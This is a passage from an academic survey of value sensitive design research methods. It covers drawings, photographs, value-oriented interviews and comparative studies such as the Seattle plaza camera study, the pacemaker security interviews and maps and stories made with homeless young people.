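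The drawings showed where people located the security. Someone who says that a secure connection "protects your information" could have either conception in mind, and a coder with only the words might mark the answer correct. A drawing of a box around the website leaves much less doubt. The finding also counted against the padlock, which browsers displayed to indicate a secure connection. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark quote the objection that the padlock conveys "the idea of a 'place' that can be made secure".

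Twenty years later, von Zezschwitz and colleagues surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users and found much the same confusion. Only 11% took the padlock to mean a secure connection and nothing else. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% expected only other things, such as protection from phishing. A multiple-choice survey can show how common a misunderstanding is, but researchers have to know about the misunderstanding before they can write the options, and drawings had revealed this one in 2002. Chrome dropped the padlock from its address bar in 2023.

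So far, the drawings are evidence of people's mental models, their working ideas of how something functions. Whether they are also evidence of values depends on why people drew the box. Ian G suggested that people had learned what to fear from the news, where thieves nearly always take data from a website and hardly ever while it is being sent. A companion paper by Friedman, Howe and colleagues, *Users’ conceptions of risks and harms on the web*, reports that 72 people from the same three communities worried mainly about risks to information, and less about risks to people or technology. Someone who draws a box around a shop's website may be wrong about encryption and still be expressing a reasonable wish for the shop to protect her card number after it arrives. A designer who notices that wish, and not only the mistake, might get the shop to stop storing card numbers instead of just writing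 a better explanation of HTTPS.

This interpretation is plausible, but the drawings cannot confirm it. The interviewer would have to ask what the box was for.

### Photographs and the list of values

Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche used cameras to address a different problem. In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), they argued that value sensitive design could make researchers less sensitive to the values of the people they were studying. Researchers usually began with a conceptual investigation and a published list of values. Someone who starts with privacy, trust and autonomy will probably find them, and may classify a remark about something else as one of the three. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche wanted researchers to begin with fieldwork and discover which values people expressed locally.

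They illustrated this with three case studies. In one, homeless people photographed their daily lives and then talked about the photographs with the researcher. The participants therefore chose much of what the interview would be about. If a man photographs a bus pass, the researcher has to ask about it, even if it is unrelated to any value on the list.

Their case against starting from a list is strong, and researchers in value sensitive design partly accepted it. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), Alan Borning, who helped found the approach, and Michael Muller recommended that anyone publishing a list of values explain whose views it reflects and in what context. But using photographs only delays the researcher's influence. The researcher still writes the instructions, decides which pictures to discuss at length, and names whatever value the man expresses when he talks about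 his bus pass. A list at least makes the researcher's expectations visible, so a reader can check whether they shaped the result.

Another disadvantage of cameras is that they cannot capture a technology that does not exist yet. The man could draw a planned app, but he could photograph only the bus stop where it would be useful.

### Robots, brains and networks

When people draw AI, they often borrow images they have seen elsewhere. In *What Does AI Look like?* (2026), Hahn analysed 30 drawings by small groups of English-language students at a Finnish university. Many showed humanoid robots, brains without bodies or network-like structures, all familiar from stock images online. Fewer showed AI in everyday settings, or as a partner in study and work.

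Students in 2026 mostly use AI by typing into a text box, so the robots are unlikely to come from experience. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images that six German print media had published with articles on AI, and found more human figures than robots. Films and image searches may therefore have had more influence than newspapers. Working in groups may also have contributed, since several people who have to agree on one picture tend to settle on something they all recognise.

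Work with children has similar limits. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher (2026), in *‘What Do Children Think About AI?’*, found that most of the primary school pupils they studied in Cyprus were unfamiliar with AI. Those who tried to define or depict it often associated it with robots or digital devices. Baroni, Brembilla and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining the Artificial*, collected written and drawn answers from 761 Italian pupils aged 6 to 13, a large number for this kind of research. But they asked "What is a robot for you?", so the drawings cannot show whether the children would have thought of robots unprompted.

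If one of Hahn's groups had drawn a robot at a teacher's desk in front of rows of silent students, the drawing could reflect a mental model (schools will replace teachers with machines), a feeling (the idea is creepy) or a value (a teacher ought to know her students personally). It might also reflect none of these, if the group had ten minutes to fill a sheet of paper and drew something they remembered from a poster.

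Follow-up questions can partly separate these possibilities. A researcher could ask what happens next in the picture, to find out what the students think the machine can do. If they say that a kind and competent robot would be just as bad, because a teacher should care how they are getting on, the picture is connected to a value. Asking for a second drawing with no robot in it would show whether they have anything in mind besides the poster. The prompt "Draw the last time AI helped you or got in your way" might work even better, because no stock image fits it.

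### Skill, symbols and interpretation

Many adults haven't drawn anything since school and are embarrassed to try. Lynch noticed that his participants tended to leave out parts of the city that were hard to draw, so an empty patch on a map might mean the streets there were complicated rather than unimportant to them. Skill and understanding are even harder to separate in children's drawings. Stanford University (2024) reports that children's ability to draw recognisable objects improves along with their ability to recognise one another's drawings. A five-year-old's vague drawing may therefore reflect both poor drawing skill and a vague idea.

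Researchers can ask participants to mark a printed map, which requires no drawing skill. Homeless young people in Seattle's University District marked safe and unsafe areas this way. Researchers can also make drawing voluntary, as *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (2018) did, but then the drawings come only from people who are comfortable drawing, who may differ from the rest in age or education. Marking a map seems better where a map makes sense.

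Conventional symbols are harder to interpret. A padlock in a drawing of a web connection may mean only "this is about security". Coders can often learn more from the padlock's position, because people have to choose where to put it and that choice can be their own. A padlock on the line between two computers suggests protection in transit, while one on the shop's website suggests a protected place.

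Asking for a drawing is worthwhile even if most of the evidence comes from the explanation, because drawing can change what people say. In the study by Krombholz and colleagues, 11 of the 18 ordinary users drew a central service that encrypted messages and passed them on. Few people would volunteer such a detail if an interviewer asked what encryption is, but to finish the drawing they had to put something between the sender and the receiver. But someone who had never thought about where encryption happens may invent a box to complete the picture, and then defend it when the interviewer asks. The researcher can guard against this by asking how sure the person is about each part.

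The results also depend on how the coder reads a drawing. Krombholz and colleagues report excellent agreement between coders, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98, a statistic that corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. They think agreement was high partly because their categories were technical, and whether a drawing includes a key leaves little room for interpretation. Most of the disagreements were about how detailed a drawing was. Coders who had to decide whether the white kitchen expresses privacy, friendship or pride in a tidy home would probably agree much less often. Showing the woman the proposed category and asking whether it fits would help, although she might accept it out of politeness.

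The researchers also tested whether their wording had influenced participants. Nearly everyone had talked about "encryption", so the researchers interviewed nine more people, changing the order of the tasks and using new questions that avoided the word. No new codes emerged, and the new participants still used the word, apparently as a synonym for security. Few studies of drawings include a check like this.

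### A small body of evidence

The evidence for value sketches is thin, much thinner than for interviews. In their survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues list six foundational studies for the value-oriented interview and two for the value sketch: the study of secure connections and the one with the Seattle maps. The secure connections study is mainly about how people think browsers work. Most research on drawings of AI is also about how people understand the technology, and much of it comes from classrooms.

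The samples are small because someone has to sit with each participant and then interpret each picture. Words are easier to collect in bulk. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative American sample for metaphors for AI and gathered over 12,000 responses. A metaphor, like a drawing, lets people express an attitude indirectly, but it takes only a few seconds to type. In September 2026, the proposal for a research workshop, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), still listed as open questions which methods suit current AI systems and how to follow mental models that change as people use the systems, which a single sketch records at only one moment.

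Neither the 2002 study nor the work on HTTPS can show what people would have said without drawing, because every participant both drew and talked. A researcher could answer much of this question by having only half the participants draw before the interview and counting the values that each half brings up. Until someone does, a design team with one hour per participant has good reason to use ten minutes for a sketch and the rest for questions.

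## Value-oriented interviews: judgements and the reasons for them

Researchers usually have to ask participants about what they write or draw, and a good deal depends on how they ask. In value sensitive design, they mostly use semi-structured interviews, which combine prepared questions with follow-up questions based on the participant's answers.

### From broken cups to cameras

Psychologists developed this kind of interview to study children. In the 1920s Jean Piaget wanted to know how children explain things like dreams and the movement of the sun. Standard tests showed whether an answer was right but little about the thinking behind it. He therefore used what he called the clinical method, starting with a prepared question and basing his next questions on the child's replies, much as a psychiatrist would. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he told children about one boy who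 breaks fifteen cups by accident and another who breaks a single cup while sneaking some jam, and asked which boy was naughtier and why. Younger children often picked the first boy because he had done more damage, while older children tended to pick the second because he had been sneaking jam.

The American psychologist Elliot Turiel used further questions to find out in what sense a child thought an act was wrong. Suppose a child says it is wrong to hit someone or to call a teacher by her first name. The interviewer asks whether each act would be all right in a school that had no rule against it. Children typically answer that hitting would still be wrong but using first names would be fine, so they treat hitting as a moral matter and first names as a convention.

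Peter Kahn, who studied how children think about nature, and Batya Friedman asked children in Houston whether it was all right or not all right to throw rubbish into a local bayou. In their survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues list later interviews of the same kind about technology. Interviewers asked teenagers about copying software and reading other people's computer files, and preschool children about a robotic dog.

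Interviewers ask for the judgement first and the reason second because each is hard to interpret without the other. In the plaza study, for example, two people might both say it is not all right to put a screen in an office that already has a window. One thinks nobody in the office has any business watching her. The other calls the screen a "complete and utter waste of energy", a remark that appears in *Coding Manual for "The Watcher and The Watched"* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2005). Moving the screen to a windowless room would satisfy the second person but not the first.

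Reasons can be just as ambiguous. "More people will be able to see the fountain" could be praise or a complaint. *The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006) reports that people gave reasons based on what the technology does, such as working like a window or extending how far people can see, with 31% of "all right" answers and 34% of "not all right" answers. The coders, like the interviewers, therefore began with the judgement. If they couldn't tell whether the speaker thought the technology was all right, they ignored the reasons.

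### The questions

In the basic question, the interviewer asks whether something is "all right" or "not all right". The wording is everyday speech, and because it includes both answers, participants can object without contradicting the interviewer. They can also object for any reason. If the interviewer asked only whether a camera violates privacy, someone who objected only to the expense would have to say no.

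The interviewer then asks "Why?" or "Why not?" The plaza script includes a reminder to get an explicit reason, since people often give something that only sounds like one. If the interviewer has just said that the system doesn't record the video, the answer "It's all right because you're not recording it" only repeats the question and is uncodable under the coding manual.

An interviewer can also describe two people who disagree and ask whose view is nearer to the participant's own. In the plaza study, one view was that the fountain is a public place where anyone can see you. The other was that passers-by can't see who is watching and don't know about the camera. Hearing both makes it easier to hold an unpopular opinion, because somebody else has apparently held it. Piaget sometimes did something similar by telling a child what another child had said. But this also gives participants reasons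 they may not have thought of. If a participant later complains about invisible watchers, the coder can't be sure that the thought was her own.

Friedman and colleagues use the term "scalable information dimensions" for features of a technology that come in degrees, such as how widespread it is, how near it is and how detailed its information is. The interviewer changes one of these and keeps everything else the same. In a study of public records online, participants said how comfortable they would be with people searching the records by state, city, postcode, neighbourhood, home address and finally name. For cameras, an interviewer might ask about one in the plaza, then ten, then one on every lamp post. A designer can use the point at which people start to object as a limit, which is more helpful than knowing that they have mixed feelings about cameras.

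Finally, the interviewer can ask about concrete cases instead of asking people to define an abstract value. The researchers asked the people in the plaza whether a handwritten diary is private, whether the same diary is private on a personal website, and whether a whispered conversation in an outdoor café is private. All 30 said that the handwritten diary was private, but 93% thought that it stopped being private online, and 57% considered the whisper private. The answers suggest that for many people privacy depends on whether someone has tried to keep others out.

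People sometimes know how they feel about a technology before they know why. *Emotional responses to human values in technology* (2022), a qualitative study of 30 people who used Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, argues that such feelings can lead a researcher to the values behind them. The plaza interviewers used feelings this way when they asked people how they felt about the camera and then asked the reason for each feeling they mentioned.

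### An older woman and her visitor

The older woman with the home monitor shows how much a second "Why?" can add. At first she only objects to the monitor, and a designer who stopped there might scrap it or add a password. Her answer to the first "Why?" splits the objection into two judgements, one about her family knowing that she has company and one about them knowing who it is.

Only the second "Why?" brings up the new friend. Using the categories from the plaza study, a coder might classify her answers like this:

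| What she says | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The family can know that somebody is visiting, so they don't worry | All right | Psychological welfare: people's feelings |
| She doesn't want them to know who it is | Not all right | None yet |
| She might have a new friend she doesn't want them to know about | Not all right | Privacy, control: she intends to keep something to herself |
| It's not their business | Not all right | Privacy, legitimate use: they have no need to know |

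The two kinds of privacy suggest different designs. If she mainly wants control, she might like a button that shares a visitor's name when she chooses. If she thinks her family has no business knowing who visits, she might resent the button, because her son could ask why she never presses it. An interviewer could find out only by describing the button to her.

It would also help if the interviewer changed one detail at a time, asking whether the family may know when the visitor came, how long the visitor stayed, and whether it was the same person as last week. The interviewee might accept the first two and refuse the third, because knowing that the same person visits regularly would reveal the friendship. A designer who had only removed names from the data would have missed this objection.

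The categories may not fit her answers perfectly, since the researchers made them for strangers in a plaza. If she said her son would disapprove of the friend, the coder could use "social condemnation". But if she said she was tired of her son running her life, the coder would have to add a category, because the manual has none for independence.

An interviewer can't keep asking "Why?" indefinitely. After three or four rounds, the interviewee may start making up reasons to be helpful, and experiments suggest that people are often wrong about their own reasons. Even a sincere and complete answer would need more work to become a rule that a system could follow.

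### The watchers and the watched

For the plaza study, the researchers put a high-definition camera on the roof of a university building and mounted a 50-inch screen over the window of an office below. After surveying passers-by, they interviewed 120 people for about 20 minutes each, in four groups, each with 15 men and 15 women. The first group was in the plaza, and the second sat in the office in front of the screen. The third looked through the office's real window and imagined a screen there, and the fourth imagined the screen while facing a closed curtain. A second coder checked 24 of the interviews, and agreement between coders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.92 for the judgements and 0.82 for the reasons.

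In the survey, 53% of respondents were surprised to learn about the camera, and 22% thought it violated their privacy. Of those who thought so, 72% wanted a law against it, and 36% said it would still violate their privacy if a big sign announced it.

The survey also asked about seven places where the screen might be. Most people (61%) gave the same answer for all of them, with 45% accepting every screen and 16% accepting none. The rest were more sensitive to place than to the size of the audience:

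| Where the live picture appears | Not all right |
|---|---|
| Office with a window, same building | 24% |
| Office without a window, same building | 28% |
| One apartment half a mile away | 47% |
| One apartment in Tokyo | 46% |
| Thousands of local homes | 42% |
| Thousands of homes in Tokyo | 44% |
| Millions of homes around the world | 43% |

It seems odd that people would mind one watcher more than millions. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a large audience may make people feel safer because more watchers could help them. Another explanation in the interviews seems to me at least as likely.

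One participant reasoned that somebody who wants the fountain on a screen at home must have a reason for watching. The participant minded a viewer in Tokyo less than one on University Avenue, because the viewer in Tokyo couldn't come over. The survey alone would have shown the odd result but not the reasons for it.

The questions also varied more than one thing at a time. An apartment half a mile away is farther than an office in the building, but it is also a private home, where no employer will notice if somebody misuses the picture. Some interviewees gave this reason. A question about an office half a mile away would have separated the effects of distance and supervision.

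The survey had shown that more women than men objected. In the interviews, the difference also depended on whether people were at the screen or in the plaza. For each of the seven places, at most one of the 15 men at the real screen objected, compared with between 27% and 53% of the women there. Men in the plaza objected significantly more than men at the screen, whereas women's views were much the same in both positions. Friedman and colleagues think that women feel more vulnerable, for example to stalking, and that this concern stays with them in either role. The reasons people gave fit this interpretation only loosely. Psychological welfare came up in 20% of objections from women in the plaza and 11% of those from men, but there were too few answers to test the difference statistically.

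Men who only imagined the screen answered like the men in the plaza. Between a third and a half of them objected to showing the picture in millions of homes, while none of the men at the real screen did. This is a problem for interviews about a technology that doesn't exist yet. The men at the real screen apparently became more tolerant once they had the view in front of them, which nobody could have learned by asking them to imagine it.

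Among the people in the plaza and those at the screen, the most common reason for objecting was that nobody had told the people on camera or asked for their consent. They gave this reason for 38% of their objections and cited privacy for 29%, even though the study was about privacy.

The last interview question added recording. In the plaza, 60% of the men and 93% of the women objected to it, far more than had objected to live video. But the survey suggests that the order of the questions produced part of the difference. Of the 250 people whose version said the system recorded the video, 28% reported privacy violations, compared with 22% of those whose version said it did not. Answers about the seven places did not differ significantly between the two versions. People who hear about recording after many questions on live video probably notice the contrast, which people who read about it at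 the start cannot do. Changing one dimension at a time is a good way to discover that recording matters to people, but it may exaggerate how much.

### Security for people with heart implants

Some pacemakers and implanted defibrillators communicate by radio, so that doctors can adjust them from a few metres away. In 2008 researchers showed that an attacker with cheap home-made equipment could change the settings of one model of defibrillator, or make it give the patient a large shock. A password would block attackers, but in an emergency it might also prevent staff at an unfamiliar hospital from adjusting the device. Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, asked patients what they thought of eight possible solutions to this problem.

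The researchers recruited patients at a Boston clinic and carried out 17 interviews, of which they dropped four because of missing answers or irregular questions. The remaining 13 patients were 68 years old on average and had lived with an implant for nearly eight years. The interviewer showed them rough mock-ups, explained each system and asked for its good and bad points. At the end, the patients said which systems they liked, which they disliked and which they would choose. The researchers could code these final answers for 11 patients:

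| System | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracelet engraved with a password | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Password tattooed as a visible barcode | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Barcode tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Wristband that blocks strangers while the patient wears it | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Same wristband, which also calls for help and warns of magnets | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Same wristband with an extra function of the patient's choice | 0 | 4 | 1 |
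| Implant that opens access when it detects an emergency | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Device that staff hold against the patient's body to gain access | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The patients' reasons are more informative than the totals. One said the bracelet would make them "feel like an invalid". A Jewish patient said a tattoo on the arm meant a concentration camp. Another patient associated tattoos with drunks, and a third had nothing against them but thought a tattoo would give people the wrong idea about her. Some patients disliked the implant that grants access automatically because it would do so without their knowledge. An engineer could solve that last problem by making the implant vibrate, but improving the tattooed barcode would not help the patient who thinks of the camps. The researchers had foreseen this association but included the tattoos because computer security experts kept suggesting them.

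Patients judged the wristband largely by what it would do for them in an emergency, though security researchers had designed it to stop an attacker. None of the 11 patients liked the basic version, but five liked the one that could call for help. Ten of the 12 patients with codable answers said they weren't worried about somebody changing their settings without permission.

To choose among the systems, Denning and colleagues adapted a technique called value dams and flows. Designers first discard any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to, then favour the options that many people like. In their survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues mention a threshold of about 7–10% for discarding an option. With 11 patients, a single objector is 9%, so this threshold would have left only the device that staff hold against the body. Denning and colleagues proposed offering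 that device together with the emergency wristband and the ultraviolet tattoo. Nine of the 11 patients would then have at least one system they liked, and the other two liked none of the eight. But emergency staff would lose time working out which system an unconscious patient had. Denning, Friedman and colleagues (2014) later also explored the needs and constraints of medical stakeholders in *Beyond Usability*.

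Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Beyond Clinical Risk*, in which 2,666 Americans imagined that they needed a pacemaker and chose between one with an internet connection, which promised better care, and one without, which was more secure. The researchers varied the description to measure what affected the choice. Trust in one's own doctor mattered a great deal, and so did describing an attack as a threat to physical safety. Whether the information came from a doctor, a regulator or the manufacturer made no detectable difference. Thirteen interviews are too few to measure these effects. But the larger study didn't offer a tattoo as an option, so participants had no reason to mention the concentration camps, and most were presumably imagining a condition they didn't have.

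Thompson and colleagues also found that people rarely changed their minds after their first choice, even when they learned of a newly discovered vulnerability. Similarly, an interviewee who is asked for a judgement first and says "all right" may go on to defend that answer. Interviewers can reduce this risk by telling people at the start that they may change their answers.

### Finding a worry and counting it

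A small number of interviews can be enough to discover a worry but not to measure how common it is. Suppose that one patient in ten has a particular worry. The chance that at least one of 13 randomly chosen patients has it is

1 − 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.75

With 30 patients, the chance rises to about 96%. The patient also has to mention the worry, so the follow-up questions are important.

There was one device that none of the 11 patients disliked. But even if one in five of all patients disliked it, there would be about a 9% chance (0.8¹¹) that 11 randomly chosen patients would include none of them, so a manufacturer shouldn't conclude that nobody will dislike it. The 11 were also not a random sample, because they were all patients at one Boston clinic who had agreed to be interviewed.

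Interviews are especially useful when the researcher's own list of values turns out to be wrong. In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) interviewed 11 people who build, market or sell AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision. They wrote three scenarios meant to bring 12 values, such as fairness and privacy, into conflict. An earlier survey had asked people to choose between values from the same list. In the interviews, most participants rarely appealed to any of the 12. Many talked about the law, company policy or what customers wanted, and one software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" A survey that offered only a choice between performance and privacy would have recorded this engineer's answer as a preference for one or the other. Still, the scenarios were about business customers, and the same people might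 have reasoned differently about an AI agent in their children's school.

Interviews are a poor guide to what people will do. A patient who likes a wristband after holding a mock-up for a few minutes may stop wearing it the third time it needs charging. Someone who objects to the camera may still take the same route past the fountain. To find out what people will do, researchers need to watch them use a working system. Friedman and colleagues mention one such system, which a company used to link three kitchen areas by video. Roughly 20% of people kept voicing privacy concerns for as long as it ran, even though it had an off switch. That is close to the 16% in the plaza survey who rejected every screen, so at least some objections of this kind last beyond the interview.

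### Leading questions

Piaget worried that children would pick up answers from the way he asked his questions, and adults do this too. Interviewers usually try to prevent it by wording questions neutrally, balancing the answer options and not mentioning the topic for as long as possible. In the plaza study, neither the recruiters nor the first questions mentioned privacy. The survey offered four positive, four neutral and four negative words for people's feelings about the camera. In the implant study, the researchers varied the order in which they presented the groups of mock-ups. They also dropped their own name for the wristband, the "Cloaker", in case it made the device sound more effective.

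These measures work up to a point. At least half the people in each interview group in the plaza study said that the camera did not violate privacy, so the questions hardly forced them to object. But the interviewer's introduction spoke of "watching people in a public place", which sounds a little sinister. Friedman and colleagues accept that their results may be an upper limit on people's concern, because they asked about privacy and not about benefits such as security. They argue that the difference between men and women still stands, since both heard the same questions. This is mostly convincing, although a word like "watching" could affect women more than men.

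A stronger remedy is to word the question differently for different people and compare their answers, as the plaza survey did with recording. This shows how much the wording matters, but it takes hundreds of participants, which few interview studies have.

### The wish to please

People may also say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. In *Yours Is Better!* (2012), Nicola Dell and colleagues measured this in 450 interviews in Bangalore. Participants were about two and a half times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical. With a foreign interviewer who needed a translator, they were five times as likely.

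Interviewers therefore show several designs at once, ask directly for criticism and try not to reveal which design is theirs. The implant study did the first two, and the patients seem to have felt free to criticise the designs. Some of the researchers had helped to invent the wristband, yet no patient liked the basic version. When people approve of a design, it is harder to rule out that they are being polite.

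Another check is to let some people answer without an interviewer. In the plaza, 750 people filled in a paper survey, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the 30 people interviewed there on the questions both groups were asked. That is reassuring, but a group of 30 would reveal only a large difference, and researchers were sitting at a table near the survey respondents.

### Small samples and cost

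The standard way to deal with small samples is to interview a few people for their reasons, then survey many to count how many share them. The plaza researchers ran their survey before their interviews, so it couldn't include reasons that came up only in the interviews. A later survey could have asked all 750 people whether they minded the camera itself or only the lack of warning. This combination works well for reasons that fit into a short question, but "I might have a new friend" would be hard to turn into a survey option without making it sound like an admission.

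Many researchers also keep interviewing until new participants stop raising new points. This is sensible for finding common concerns. But by the arithmetic above, 30 interviews will probably miss a worry that only one person in fifty has, and the researchers won't know they missed it.

Most of the work comes after the interviews. The 120 conversations in the plaza study took about 40 hours and produced some 1,160 pages of transcript. Four people then met frequently over six to eight months to develop the coding manual from half of them. Friedman and colleagues published the manual for others to use and modify, which saves later teams much of this work. Researchers later ran a comparative study in Sweden. But a team that borrows the categories will also have their gaps, such as the lack of a category for independence. Language models can now conduct interviews cheaply, but a design team with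 little money may still do better with 15 careful interviews and a short survey than with 120 transcripts it doesn't have time to read.

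## Comparative studies of the methods

Studies of value scenarios, value sketches and interviews usually differ in their participants, technology and questions, so a designer with one hour per participant can't tell from them which method to use. Studies that try several methods on the same people are more informative.

### Maps, stories and discussions in Seattle

In *Improving the Safety of Homeless Young People with Mobile Phones* (2011), Woelfer, Iverson and colleagues did this with 43 people in Seattle's University District. Nineteen were homeless young people aged 19 to 32. The others were four women who worked at agencies for the homeless, two university police officers, and 18 people at a street fair.

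All the participants did the tasks in the same order. They marked safe places in green and unsafe ones in red on a printed map, filled in a survey, and wrote a story about how a phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. Then they discussed safety with the researchers, who had prepared 15 questions, such as what made people feel less safe in the district. The questions were more open than asking whether something was "all right or not all right", so the discussions were not quite value-oriented interviews. The researchers deliberately did not define safety at any point.

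The researchers excluded the maps from the street fair because they did not deal with the safety of homeless young people. The remaining 50 maps came from 25 people, who had each marked one for the day and one for the night. Coders sorted the marks into spots, paths and regions. They coded the stories for the situation, the main character's purpose, the phone feature that mattered, and whose welfare was at stake. Agreement between coders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.788 for the maps and 0.815 for the stories. Coders can apparently classify drawings about as consistently as stories, at least when the drawings are marks on a printed map.

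The young people marked service agencies 32 times, 28 of them as safe, and marked churches as safe in 10 of 11 cases. They marked the row of fraternity houses as unsafe, along with every bar on their maps. Six of the seven maps that marked the university campus showed it as unsafe. The result for the agencies may be too favourable, because agency staff recruited the young people and the sessions took place at a well-known drop-in centre, so anyone who felt unsafe at the agencies was less likely to be there.

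The stories were short, averaging 44 words. About half followed one plot, in which something goes wrong and the main character phones for help. This was the obvious story to write, since the researchers had asked how a phone could help.

A designer could learn more from the unusual responses. One young woman wrote that a "weirdo" is less likely to pick up a hitchhiker who is holding a phone to her ear. The phone protects the hitchhiker by being visible, even if nobody is on the line. A young man wrote that phones don't keep people safe, because someone who reports a crime to the police might get beaten up later for snitching. Another thought that an expensive phone could make a bad situation worse. These ideas would be hard to mark on a map, because they concern how people react to a phone rather than places.

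Woelfer and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups' stories, but this is weak evidence that the groups agreed. If a theme had appeared in 6 of the 19 young people's stories (32%) and 11 of the 18 from the street fair (61%), the difference would still have missed the usual threshold for significance. With only two police officers, the researchers could hardly have detected any difference between the police and the rest.

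### Calling the police

The maps and the stories gave different impressions of the police. The young people's maps contained a fair number of negative statements about the police and no positive ones. One map showed the "cop shop" as a red rectangle on a green street. Yet in their stories and the discussion, they indicated that they would call the police in some emergencies.

The reverse happened with the service agencies. All the young women marked them as safe, but in the discussion they were frustrated with things particular staff had done. One young man said that people think service providers are friendly when really "they are harsh".

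A designer who had seen only the maps might have left out a button for calling the police, and sent every alert to an agency without asking the young person first. Someone with only the stories would have known much less about which parts of the district to avoid.

The maps and stories may have brought out different values partly because the tasks had different topics. The map was about places, and the story was about a phone in a dangerous moment. A young woman can stay away from the police station every day and still ring the police when a man attacks her. If the researchers had asked people to mark where they would be willing to call the police, the maps might have looked more like the stories.

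The plaza study partly supports this explanation, because people there gave similar answers on paper and to an interviewer. The question people are asked may matter more than whether they write, draw or talk. In practice the question and the format are hard to separate, since a map suits questions about places and a story suits questions about events.

The order of the tasks could also have contributed. Everyone marked dangerous places first, then wrote a story about phones, then took part in the discussion. The young people may have been more generous to the police in the discussion because they had been thinking about emergencies for an hour. Having half the participants start with the story would have shown whether the order mattered.

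The young people also took part in two groups, one of men and one of women, while each person from the street fair talked to a researcher alone. Telling a researcher that you would call the police is harder in front of friends who despise snitching. The young people may therefore have understated their willingness to call, which makes the willingness they did express more believable.

Woelfer and colleagues got a better design idea from the methods together than they could have got from any one of them. In the discussions, they learned that homeless young people needed electricity to charge their phones. The maps showed that these young people considered the campus, the student housing and the police station unsafe, which ruled out several obvious places for a socket. The researchers therefore suggested charging points that could move around the district, perhaps on large tricycles. Moving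 them would also prevent any one spot from becoming known as the place for the homeless.

### The three little pigs

One young person told the group, "Letting people know where I feel safe, makes me feel less safe." An accurate map of safe places could endanger somebody who sleeps outdoors if it reached a person who meant them harm.

Woelfer and colleagues had expected this problem, so they let participants decide how much to reveal by telling them that the story could be real or fictional. One young man wrote a fairy tale about three little pigs, one living in a house, one on the street and one in a squat. A big bad wolf was looking for a squatter, and the pigs warned one another by phone and by word of mouth. Another young man openly described a similar event, in which his friends rang to tell him that "the boys" were coming and he had time to put his weed away.

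Both stories would lead a designer to the same feature, a quick way for friends to warn one another, but the person who wrote the fairy tale did not admit anything.

The maps also let participants keep details private. Three participants marked ordinary-looking places as safe or unsafe without explanation. Woelfer and colleagues suspect that some of these marks stand for a fight or something else the person preferred not to discuss, and they call this "distancing". This is plausible, but a person might also leave a mark unexplained out of boredom. The researchers could not easily find out which, because pressing for details would take away that privacy and might make people stop talking.

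Fiction is less useful when designers want to know what happens and how often. In a story by one of the service providers, a young woman photographs a man who is harassing her where she sleeps, and the police use the picture to arrest him. Readers can't tell from the story whether this ever happened, so it is no evidence that a photograph would get anyone arrested. It is still good evidence that the writer wants young people to be able to document abuse.

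Interviewers can offer some of the same protection by asking what a person in the participant's position might do, but the participant still has to answer aloud to someone who can ask another question.

### From stories to prototypes

Researchers in Seattle later used stories to help people design. In *A value sensitive action-reflection model* (Yoo, Huldtgren and colleagues, 2013), homeless young people, service providers and police officers made models of phones and other safety devices out of paper and clay. The researchers then gave them Envisioning Cards and value scenarios that stakeholders had written, to prompt them to reconsider what they had made.

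A participant who had made a phone with a loud alarm might read the story about snitching and replace the alarm with a hidden button. The story would then affect the design directly, without a researcher first translating it into a category such as "calling for help".

*Value Sensitive Action Reflection Model*, an online guide to the method, recommends that participants revise their prototype twice, once from a stakeholder's perspective and once from a user's, and then show it to the others and reflect on it. This could help with indirect stakeholders in particular. Someone who has just designed a phone for herself may not think about the person it records until she has to take that person's perspective.

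Researchers could use the same exercise to compare methods. One group could revise its prototypes after reading a story, another after studying a marked map, and another after reading answers from an interview. A fourth group should get only more time, because people often improve a design on the second attempt without any prompt. Without that group, a researcher could easily mistake the effect of the extra half hour for an effect of the story.

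### A questionnaire, photographs and labels

Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues (2011), in *Elicitation of situated values*, compared three ways of finding out what people value in a particular situation, here their work. For a week, six participants photographed things that were important to them, at work and in their free time, and labelled the pictures. They also completed the Portrait Value Questionnaire, a standard psychological test that describes imaginary people, such as someone who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. The answers give a score for each of ten broad values. The next day, the participants explained their pictures in an interview, and the researchers worked out which values the participants had expressed.

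Most of the values appeared in all three sets of results, but some results differed sharply. According to the questionnaire, universalism, a concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, was important to four of the six participants, but it hardly came up in the pictures or the interviews. A 53-year-old senior manager talked about results, recognition and pride, yet achievement was not among the important values in his questionnaire. Power ranked fourth in the questionnaire of a man who had recently started his own business, but Pommeranz and colleagues found no sign of it in what he said or in his labels.

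They suggest that the business owner's beliefs about what matters may differ from what matters in his daily life. That could also explain the result for universalism, because it is much easier to agree that everyone deserves equal treatment than to photograph an example of it during a workday.

The interviews were best at connecting a value to a situation. The manager had photographed a traffic jam and explained that, when he wasn't late, sitting alone in the car with music was one of the few relaxing parts of his day. The business owner needed clients but had turned down two contracts because the work didn't fit his idea of the company. The nearest value in the questionnaire, "self-direction", describes his choice accurately but would not help a designer much.

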